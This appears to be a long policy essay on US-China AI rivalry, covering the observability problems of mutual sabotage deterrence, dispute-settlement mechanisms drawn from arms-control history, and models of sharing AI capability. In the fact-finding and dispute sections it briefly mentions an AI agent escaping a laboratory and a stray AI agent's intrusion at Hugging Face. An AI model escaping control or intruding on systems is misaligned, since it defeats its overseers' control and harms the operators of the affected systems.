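Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China cannot watch each other well enough for MAIM to be stable. Counts of chips and data centers can miss gains from better algorithms. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less hardware than its American competitors. Spies may not be able to report a burst of progress before it ends, and they have many laboratories to watch.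 Spying could also provoke a crisis, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

Mistakes could go in either direction. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, or they might miss a new method. Each government would also have a reason to strike first, because it would know that the other might strike on a false suspicion.

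Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that the uncertainty would remain, but a policy of striking before a rival succeeds makes it more dangerous. If leaders rate the harm they would suffer from a rival's domination at 100, and from an attack certain to stop it at 20, they should attack once they believe there is more than a 20 percent chance that the rival is about to succeed. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit projects that were not about to succeed. Leaders would wait longer if they expected a more harmful war, and strike sooner if they feared domination more.

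#### Where to draw the line

AI improves gradually, without an unmistakable event like a missile launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect a leading state to advance in steps too small to justify an attack, until it is too late to attack.

Supporters of MAIM suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that this could take days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put it at months to years. They add that a vague threat can work too, since nobody has blacked out the American power grid by cyberattack even though Washington has never said exactly what would trigger a response. However, few governments have had much reason to cause such a blackout in peacetime, while every step forward in an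 AI race brings a benefit, so this example is weak evidence that a vague threat would work in such a race.

Companies are also likely to hand over their research to AI gradually. An inspector could tell a laboratory with a thousand human researchers from one with none, but the dispute would be about laboratories that fall between the two.

#### Protected and scattered sites

Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors, considers the basic threat not credible in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In his view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If one side reached superintelligence before being attacked, it might be able to block the attack.

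Protecting AI projects better would also change which threats rivals could make. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over racing, partly because mutual threats would slow both sides. But it warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore depends on security strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for a rival government to watch and damage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* identifies this narrow range and leaves open whether real projects would stay inside it.

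Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A government would find this hard to accept, because the security that stops a rival's saboteurs also stops everyone else's.

#### Escalation

An attack on a data center might escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. That risk might deter a Chinese leader from sabotaging an American AI project, which would make the threat of sabotage less effective at deterring the United States.

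Supporters reply that states would begin with mild interference, and that each step would show the rival what the attacker won't tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja also say MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. These two replies are hard to reconcile. A laboratory that blames a software fault for its failed training run has received no warning, and one that suspects the wrong country may help start a war with that country. If the attacker reveals itself to make the warning clear, it invites retaliation.

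Stealing a rival's model would be less violent. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the theory argued that theft is also a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. The victim could keep using its model and would have less reason to retaliate than after an explosion, but theft also spreads the technology.

### Later assessments

In December 2025, Delaney estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM would delay AI by at least six months. The estimate is the product of three probabilities: 70 percent that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 percent that China would then act, and 60 percent that the United States would back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. With 80 percent at each step, it would be 51 percent. Delaney's estimate is high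 enough that governments can't ignore the possibility of sabotage, but too low for them to rely on it.

In an essay published after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and over a long time, so that no single moment offers one side complete dominance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make their societies and computing systems harder to damage. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. If he is wrong and a sudden leap is possible, the promise would be hardest to keep when it mattered most.

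Research published in 2026 has mostly looked for alternatives of this kind, such as Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers whether a leading state could reassure its rivals by instructing its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Rivals would want to verify those instructions and worry that the leader could replace them later.

Hardening data centers and dispersing them widely makes them safer from a mistaken attack, but it also makes an arms control treaty harder to enforce by attacking them. If the United States and China want each to be able to stop the other from cheating, they have to leave some of their computing exposed. If they mainly fear a surprise attack, they should protect it. Protection seems the safer choice as long as intelligence about AI is poor, because a false alarm would do less damage if the data centers were protected.

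### Would a body steady the standoff or license attacks?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats of sabotage could lead rivals to cooperate. Rivals would not accept a voluntary halt, they say, unless each could detect and stop the other's violations, and the danger of sabotage would give both a reason to let inspectors in. An international body could then decide what counts as a recursion, keep a list of declared projects and ask for an explanation before anyone acts. These measures would make an attack on a harmless project less likely.

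A finding that a country broke an agreement could also give an attacker a justification. In November 2002 the Security Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations to disarm and warned of serious consequences. The United States and Britain failed to get explicit permission for an invasion but invaded anyway, claiming that the Council's earlier resolutions were enough.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel had prepared the operation long before and would probably have attacked without the board's decision. Iran nevertheless accused the agency of clearing the way for the attack and suspended cooperation with it in July, so inspectors lost the access they needed to check what remained of Iran's nuclear program.

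In both cases strong states attacked weaker ones. An official finding against a country such as Iran could make an attack easier to defend in public. A finding against the United States or China would do less to encourage an attack, because attackers would still fear nuclear retaliation. An international AI body is therefore more likely to steady relations between the major powers than to set them against each other, but smaller states have good reason to worry about how powerful states would use its findings.

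An agreement could reduce that danger by stating that a finding of fact does not authorize force, and by listing the steps that must follow, with a deadline for each. The phrase "other means at their disposal" in the MIRI report does the opposite, since it lets each government decide for itself what the finding permits.

One provision of the MIRI draft offers a better model. If inspectors cannot establish what a data center's chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This gives a frightened rival most of what it would gain from bombing the building, and the owner can turn the chips back on if the suspicion proves wrong. Governments might abuse the rule to delay a competitor, so it would need a time limit and a penalty for repeated false accusations. It would also work only at sites inspectors already know about, and only if the owner agreed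 to switch off the chips.

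## Settling disputes between major powers

A government accused of breaking an agreement can deny the facts, or admit them and argue that the agreement allows what it did. If nobody can settle the dispute, each side acts on its own conclusion. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit the size of AI training projects. American satellites photograph new power lines at an aluminum smelter in western China, and the United States accuses China of secretly running a project there that exceeds the limit.

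Four procedures could deal with this accusation.

| Procedure | Who decides | Does the result bind? | Main cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The two governments | Only if both agree | The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989 |
| Mediation | The two governments, with proposals from a third party | Only if both accept | The Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Fact-finding | Technical experts, who rule only on facts | Usually not | Chemical attacks in Syria |
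| Court or arbitration | Judges or arbitrators | Yes, in law | *Nicaragua v. United States*, 1986; South China Sea, 2016 |

### Six years of argument over a radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defenses against missiles, set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two sides could raise complaints. The commission had no judges or investigators, and each side chose what information to share. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that each government decided for itself whether the other was complying.

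The two governments could often settle questions that the treaty left unclear. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes how they turned disputed points into agreed statements, for example on what counted as testing equipment "in ABM mode." FAS's *Standing Consultative Commission* reproduces another understanding, about which sites counted as test ranges. An AI agreement would raise similar questions, which officials could settle before anyone makes an accusation. For example, they could decide whether ten small training runs count as one large run if engineers later combine the results.

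In July 1983 the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required such radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not guide interceptors over its own territory. This one was far inland. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop building until the two sides had resolved the dispute. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and refused.

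Moscow claimed that the Krasnoyarsk radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It also complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain, and Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit. But an internal Soviet note from December 1986 admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty. In 1987 three members of the US Congress visited the site. They found that the radar's location and direction violated the treaty, and they doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space. But they largely agreed that it was unsuitable for guiding interceptors.

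Even then, the dispute lasted two more years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* quotes Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, dismissing the commission as a place to discuss ambiguities when "the problem is violations." Documents in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* show that American officials preparing for a review of the treaty planned to state their position on the main disputes without negotiating over them.

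Moscow agreed to give up the radar because keeping it endangered agreements it wanted more. Washington warned that it would conclude no further treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* (Stefanovich, 2020) adds that Moscow wanted to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, since withdrawal would have freed Washington to build President Reagan's planned missile defense. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989.

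Both sides could argue about the radar for six years without much danger because it made little military difference. A secret training project might finish in months, so consultation over the smelter would need to begin with a pause like the one Ellis requested. Starodubov's refusal shows why the agreement should commit both sides to that pause before a dispute arises.

#### A red box and a hidden missile

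Governments can also use consultation to save an agreement by bending its rules. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, essentially an existing missile with several warheads instead of one. The START treaty prohibited adding warheads to existing types and required a new type to be substantially different. Podvig and Woolf believe the United States made a political decision not to object. The treaty's commission agreed that a red-painted box on the missile's container would distinguish it from the older type. A similar compromise over the smelter could avoid a quarrel, but it would not reassure a government that was worried about what the computers inside were doing.

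The United States and Russia failed to settle a dispute over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States began complaining about a Russian cruise missile in 2013, but the treaty's commission did not meet about it until late 2016, and the United States did not identify the missile until late 2017. It never released its evidence that Russia had deployed the same missile that Russia had tested to a banned range. Russia denied the violation, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

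Podvig and Woolf blame both the secrecy and the two governments' weak commitment to the treaty. Accusations about hidden AI projects would often rest on intelligence too. American officials who wanted Beijing to answer the charge about the smelter would first have to decide which satellite images and intercepted messages they could safely show.

### A mediator for Kennedy and Khrushchev

On October 24, 1962, as an American naval blockade of Cuba took effect, UN Secretary-General U Thant asked the Soviet Union to suspend arms shipments to Cuba and the United States to suspend the blockade, both for two or three weeks. American officials disliked the appeal because it did not mention the Soviet missiles already on the island. The Soviet ambassador to the UN complained that Thant had not condemned the blockade, but Nikita Khrushchev accepted the proposal the next day.

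Thant's second appeal came largely from Washington. *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009) describes how President Kennedy looked for a way to let the Soviets stop their ships "without looking like they completely crawled down." On the morning of October 25, the American ambassador to the UN gave Thant a page of points. That afternoon Thant sent them to Khrushchev, almost word for word, as his own proposal. Khrushchev then ordered his ships to stay out of the blockade zone, which would have looked like surrender if he had done it at Kennedy's request.

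Thant also promoted the exchange at the center of the final settlement, in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles and the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Some historians think a Soviet official may have suggested this exchange to him. In case Kennedy had to publicly accept trading the missiles in Cuba for American missiles in Turkey, he prepared to have Thant propose that trade.

For decades, most histories of the crisis gave Thant very little attention. Dorn and Pauk argue that he played a significant role in ending it. Sherwin (2020) goes further in *Gambling with armageddon*, suggesting that the crisis might have ended in violence without the United Nations. *Peacemaker*, by Thant's grandson, the historian Thant Myint-U, also credits him with helping to prevent nuclear war.

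The strongest of these claims go beyond the evidence. According to the National Security Archive's *The "Eyeball to Eyeball" Myth* (2008), the Soviet ships carrying missiles were already heading home on October 24, at least 500 nautical miles from the nearest American warship. Thant's appeals cannot have turned them around. Khrushchev also feared an American invasion, and Kennedy's brother secretly promised him that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. Thant's clearest contribution was to make it easier for Khrushchev to hold back the ships that were still approaching. Kennedy might have found another messenger, but few people could have publicly made the same request of both leaders.

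A mediator in the smelter dispute could propose that China switch off the site's computers for three weeks while the United States postpones its next restrictions on chips. Beijing could then present the pause as a favor to the UN. But the mediator could not tell Washington what the computers had been doing, and would need consent from any third country whose territory was involved. Thant could not get UN inspectors into Cuba because Fidel Castro, whom neither superpower had consulted about the settlement, refused to admit them.

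The timing of mediation also matters. Shannon and colleagues cite research that found early mediation shortened disputes, but also research suggesting that outsiders can prolong a war by interrupting it while one side is clearly winning. The winning side has little reason to settle if it still expects to gain by fighting on. In a dispute over AI, a state that was breaking an agreement could finish the prohibited work during negotiations if its computers were left running.

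### Chemical weapons investigators in Syria

In fact-finding, experts establish what happened and governments decide what to do about it. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. UN investigators confirmed in September that someone had used sarin, but they had no mandate to say who. Two days before they reported, the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals.

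That agreement averted an American attack on a Russian ally, but the investigators deserve little credit for it. Washington had threatened to use force, and Moscow wanted to prevent that.

Chemical attacks in Syria continued, and Russia contested any finding that blamed the Syrian government. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify those responsible. The team blamed Syrian government forces for some attacks and the Islamic State for others. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name perpetrators itself, so Russia could no longer use its veto to block attribution. OPCW investigators later blamed Syrian forces for several more attacks, and Russia rejected their conclusions.

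The findings also came too late to guide decisions about force. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in April 2017, three days after a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. A year later it struck Syria again, with Britain and France, a week after an attack in Douma. In both cases the governments relied on their own intelligence. The investigations did provide a basis for later action, including the OPCW's suspension of Syria's voting rights in 2021.

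An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by choosing the experts in advance and giving them a right of access that neither government can veto. At the smelter, they would answer a narrow question, such as whether the computers had trained a model above the limit. Nobody would need to investigate who was responsible, because China would be responsible for projects on its territory. But if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory, the experts would mainly have to trace its owner, and a government that disliked their finding could attack their methods, as Russia did over Syria.

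### Rulings that major powers rejected

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority, which the United States had done for many disputes in a 1946 declaration. When the judges decided that the declaration covered Nicaragua's case, the United States stopped taking part. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbors. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

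China did much the same in the South China Sea. The Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined, but China refused to take part. In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled that China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of that sea had no legal basis, and China declared the ruling void.

The bargaining model helps explain why powerful states defy such rulings. In the earlier example, state A prefers war to receiving less than 0.5 of the stake, and state B prefers war to receiving less than 0.3. A mediator can propose giving 0.6 to A, which both prefer to fighting. But a court deciding who has the legal right may award everything to B. Suppose either state would lose another 0.2 in trade and reputation by defying the court. A would then obey a ruling that gave it at least 0.3, and B one that gave it at least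 0.1, but either would still defy a ruling that gave it nothing.

In the smelter dispute, a court would be most useful if the two governments agreed on the facts but disagreed about what the limit meant. It would be much less useful if China denied the project existed, because the judges would depend on evidence that China controlled. The case could also take years. Nicaragua waited more than two years for its judgment, and the Philippines waited more than three.

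#### Do rejected rulings matter later?

Nicaragua's case provides little support for the argument, made by some international lawyers, that governments quietly adjust to rulings they have publicly rejected. Congress stopped military aid to the contras in 1988, but the Iran–contra scandal and a Central American peace plan explain that decision better than the ruling does. The case's clearest effect on American policy was to make the United States more wary of the court. In October 1985, before the final judgment, the United States announced that it was withdrawing its general acceptance of the court's authority.

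In October 2016 China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, where the arbitrators had said they had a right to fish. But this followed a visit to Beijing by the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, who had set the award aside to improve relations. In 2019 a CSIS project judged that China was complying with only two of the award's 11 parts, and the Chinese coast guard has since used water cannon against Philippine boats. The award had more influence on other countries, such as the United States, which aligned its position on China's maritime claims with the award in July 2020.

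The dispute over Russia's 2013 seizure of the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* is a better example of later adjustment. The Netherlands, where the ship was registered, took Russia to an international tribunal, which ordered the release of the ship and crew. Russia refused to take part, but it freed the crew the next month under an amnesty, which let it avoid appearing to obey the order, and it returned the ship in 2014. Arbitrators later awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million, and in 2019 Russia settled the case for €2.7 million, a trivial sum for Russia.

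These cases suggest that a ruling can influence a major power that has rejected it, if complying requires little sacrifice and the government can give another reason for doing so. Stopping an AI project that leaders considered vital would meet neither condition.

### What research finds about binding settlement

Research on a wider range of states is more favorable to courts. Mitchell and Hensel, in *International institutions and compliance with agreements*, studied disputes over land, sea areas and rivers. They found that states were more likely to keep agreements when an international institution, rather than another kind of third party, had helped manage the dispute. The advantage was greatest when the institution's decision was binding. States were also more likely to comply when both belonged to institutions meant to promote peace, even if those institutions did not intervene.

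As with membership, selection may explain part of this effect, since two governments that agree in advance to accept a judge's decision on a border river may already be willing to lose. The results therefore do not show that the same judge could settle a dispute over an AI project that either side considered essential to its survival.

Later work by Mitchell and Andrew Owsiak on maritime claims suggests a less direct benefit. If governments know which court would hear a case, they can better predict the outcome and may settle beforehand. That could help with disputes about definitions in an AI agreement, as long as both governments believe the case would otherwise go to court.

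### A trade court without judges

The World Trade Organization once had one of the strongest systems for settling disputes between major powers. A panel of experts ruled first, and either side could appeal to a seven-member Appellate Body. A losing government that did not comply faced trade retaliation. The United States and China both won and lost cases there.

American officials came to believe that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was exceeding its powers, and the United States blocked new appointments. The body needs three members to hear a case and has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when it fell below that number. By early 2025, about 130 countries supported a proposal to start filling the seats, and the United States had blocked it more than 80 times.

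A government that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can now file an appeal that nobody can hear, which stops the ruling from taking effect. The United States did this in January 2023, after a panel ruled against its steel and aluminum tariffs. It also argued that the tariffs were a matter of national security, which the WTO had no authority to judge.

China, the European Union and other members created a substitute in 2020, in which arbitrators hear appeals between governments that have joined. The United States has not joined. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled partly against China in a European complaint about Chinese court orders that kept owners of technology patents from suing abroad. So a major power can agree to binding decisions about technology, at least when the dispute is commercial and the power wants the same protection for its own complaints.

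### Dispute clauses in AI agreements

Existing AI agreements and proposals rely mostly on consultation. Under the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, governments that disagree about its meaning should negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice, and no court has automatic authority over the dispute. The convention also excludes national defense, and China and Russia have not signed it.

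In the MIRI draft, the governing council could decide disputes between small members. The United States and China can each block the council, so in a dispute between them it would work much like the old Standing Consultative Commission. Scher and colleagues give the two governments this power because the agreement could not work without them. They also want each government to be able to check the other's compliance independently.

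The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members take a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both agree. An AI agreement could set stricter rules for establishing facts without giving a court power over national security. It could require talks within two days of a complaint, with the disputed computers switched off during the talks, and a visit by experts within a week if the talks failed. Arbitrators could be limited to interpreting the agreement's terms. Each government would still judge for itself whether a proven violation justified leaving.

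### Which AI quarrels could governments submit?

The United States is very unlikely to let anyone else rule on its chip controls. China filed a complaint about them at the WTO in December 2022, and Washington replied that the organization was the wrong place to discuss national security. The complaint has not produced a ruling. Even if a panel found against the United States, Washington could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. American and Chinese officials could still consult about narrower problems, such as how a civilian buyer can show that its chips will not go to an army.

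Allegations of copying are slightly better suited to investigation by outside experts. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. In February 2026 Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies. Experts could compare account records with training data, but the companies would have to reveal valuable secrets. Governments also haven't agreed when training a model on another model's answers becomes theft, so the experts could establish what happened without settling whether it was wrong.

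Intrusions by stray AI agents, like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, are the most promising subject for joint fact-finding because the victim wants to know who controlled the agent, and a government that did not order the intrusion wants to prove its innocence. The United States and China could choose a small group of investigators now, agree on which server records to preserve, and let the group examine a minor case first. A government that had ordered an attack would probably refuse to cooperate, but an innocent one might also refuse if the records would reveal how its spies or leading companies work.

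## Sharing AI capability to reduce the fear of falling behind

A way to settle disputes does little to reassure a state whose rival obeys every rule and still pulls ahead, because that state fears the future balance of power. The leading state could ease this fear by sharing some of its AI technology. In the earlier example of preventive war, state A had no reason to attack if it expected at least a 0.6 chance of winning a later war. If access to AI kept A's chance from falling below that level, A would have no motive to attack.

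If the leading state, B, shared cheap medicines or a cut of AI profits, peace would become more valuable to the state behind it, A. But B could stop supplying them once it was strong, and A would foresee this. B could not easily take back a trained model or the knowledge of how to build one, so sharing these would reassure A more. It would also be more dangerous for B, because A might use them to overtake it. That risk would give B a reason to attack early.

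### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two states. In each round, either state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. Discoveries bring immediate benefits, and each has a small chance of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives one state a lasting advantage at the other's expense. Neither state knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take.

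In one deal that researchers have studied, the laggard gives up research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between the two stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to acting as they would without one, which usually means racing.

A laggard that is close behind would rather race, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research produces a discovery in 40 percent of rounds, each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough, and the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning. The two states cooperate only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more the leader refuses to share. If the harm from losing is no greater than the benefit of winning, the leader never shares,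 because it doesn't fear a race enough.

A large gap in AI capability can prevent a race when ordinary AI discoveries are worth little, because the side that is far behind either gives up or accepts the deal. No deal is possible, whatever the size of the gap, if those discoveries are worth a great deal.

Payments alone would not keep the laggard out of the race, because the gap would keep growing until the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before it is too late, so the leader has no reason to begin paying. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard always stays close enough to resume the race.

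The deal can hold even when cheating is possible. A laggard that can do research in secret may still choose not to if the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do serious harm. If the leader can hide discoveries, it could instead share something on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader may have nothing to share on the due date, and the laggard cannot tell this from a broken promise.

The model has a serious gap as an account of how to prevent war. The laggard agrees to let the leader reach transformative AI first, and the leader does not share that last discovery. The deal therefore slows the race and prevents accidents but does not stop the final shift in power. Stafford and Trager do not include attack among the laggard's options, and they suggest conflict and sabotage as subjects for later work. A government that would rather fight than lose the race would not accept the deal.

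### When catching up makes a race more dangerous

Sharing can also affect how careful states are. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that divide their effort between winning a race for a military technology and making it safe. The winner deploys the technology, and the more it has neglected safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states. "Enmity," which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a state loses if its rival wins and no disaster follows.

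In the extreme case, any lead in performance, however small, wins the race. If both states know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.45 and enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If shared technology narrows the gap to 0.09, that chance rises to 90 percent. If the leader instead keeps its technology, so the gap stays at 0.45, but promises the loser part of the gains, which halves enmity to 0.45, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

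Sharing the gains from AI may therefore be safer than sharing the capability. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, promising the loser a large enough share removes the reason to race. But the winner has to keep its promise to share. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a penalty for breaking a promise might look large today but seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and that a later government may have different aims from the one that made the promise.

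Models differ on how the capability gap affects bitter rivals. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and co-authors found that a larger gap increases risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also finds that a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it catch up could add a second source of accidents.

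#### Telling a rival how strong you are

In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, disclosing capabilities usually makes a race safer. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close neglect safety to get ahead. Disclosure makes the race more dangerous when small leads matter a great deal. In the paper's illustration, this happens once a state could raise its chance of winning against an equal rival from 50 to about 95 percent by giving up half of its possible safety effort.

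Accurate information about a rival's capability can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information could have slowed that buildup. But when the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that they were narrowly behind, President Eisenhower made the US satellite program a higher priority.

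Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes a stronger case for openness. It models two firms that can slow down at any time to let safety research catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to each other in this way. Disclosure is therefore most useful while rivals still have time to slow down, and riskiest when evenly matched rivals are in the last stage of the race.

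### Three ways to share

Governments could share AI through a joint laboratory, through access in return for limits, or within an alliance.

| Design | Who joins | What members share | Who controls the model | Likely effect on a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory open to rivals | The United States, China and others | Research, computing and finished models | A joint board | Reassuring if no member can take the model and leave |
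| Access in return for limits | Any state that accepts inspection | Chips, or use of models | The supplier | Some reassurance, but also dependence |
| US-led allied project | The United States, its allies and their companies | Costs, chips and models, within the alliance | The United States, perhaps with an allied veto | Probably threatening |

A joint laboratory would do the most to reduce the fear of falling behind, because both rivals would get each advance at the same time. It would work only if they also stopped or limited their national projects, and each would again need a way to verify that the other had done so. The host country could seize the site, and any member's staff could copy the model or take home what they had learned. Engineers could split the digital keys so that the model ran only with both governments' consent, but that would not stop researchers from using their knowledge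 elsewhere.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that rivals can work together on a difficult project. The United States, China and Russia are all members, and Russia stayed in after invading Ukraine in 2022. But nobody expects a quick military advantage from ITER, so its members have little reason to take the results and leave.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the idea of giving states access in return for accepting limits. An International AI Agency would promote research, spread the benefits of AI and check safeguards. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear equipment that suppliers control.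 This gives the supplying countries a lot of leverage.

This kind of leverage works better on small states than on China. A supplier can stop exporting chips in the next dispute, and it can cut off access to a model over the internet in seconds. As with the cash payments in Stafford and Trager's model, the country that is behind has no way to hold the leader to its promise. A major power would probably accept the chips and keep building its own.

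Belfield's allied project would bring the largest training runs together in highly secure facilities. Belfield expects it to be less adversarial than a project run by one country or by technology companies. Agreements with adversaries would come only in the fifth and last phase, and until then China would face a richer and better-protected opponent. The project could be less threatening if the allies had a real veto over its military use, because a promise of restraint is easier to believe when several governments must agree to break it. But Chinese leaders might doubt that the allies would use that veto against Washington.

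### What happened with nuclear technology

#### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee proposed an international authority that would own or control all the world's dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to plants that made bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its own soil would not gain a decisive lead. Spreading copies of an AI model among countries would not give the same protection, because anyone who stole one copy would have the whole model.

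Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, adding penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December a UN commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the talks produced no agreement.

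*International control of powerful technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this period that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence. But that support did not settle which country would take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Stalin had also made the bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima, and may not have accepted any version of international control. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

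A joint AI laboratory would raise the same question of who acts first, because the United States would want limits in place before it shared its best models, and China would want the models before it accepted limits. Stafford and Trager's method of exchanging one discovery at a time makes each exchange less risky, but it can't reduce the risk of sharing a single breakthrough that decides the race.

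#### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest exchange, Atoms for Peace. Nuclear powers would give uranium to a new international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it never became the large uranium bank he had described, and most nuclear help went directly from one government to another.

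Countries without the bomb later demanded such help in exchange for agreeing not to build one. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should stop weapons technology from spreading. Several countries that could have built a bomb within years objected that they would get nothing in return. In 1967 the two superpowers began adding guarantees of access to civilian technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

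Stafford and Trager see this as evidence for their model, arguing that the superpowers shared because some laggards were close enough to be a threat. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a trade. According to Stafford and Trager, he argues that the United States had not committed to helping members and was willing to help some non-members too. But he accepts that many countries said they could not join without getting something in return.

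#### Did civilian help speed up weapons programs?

India showed the danger of sharing nuclear technology in 1974, when it tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Kroenig's 2009 study linked the spread of nuclear weapons to sensitive assistance, such as help building plants that make bomb material. Matthew Fuhrmann found in the same year that even ordinary civilian cooperation made weapons programs more likely. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar link for technical help from the IAEA.

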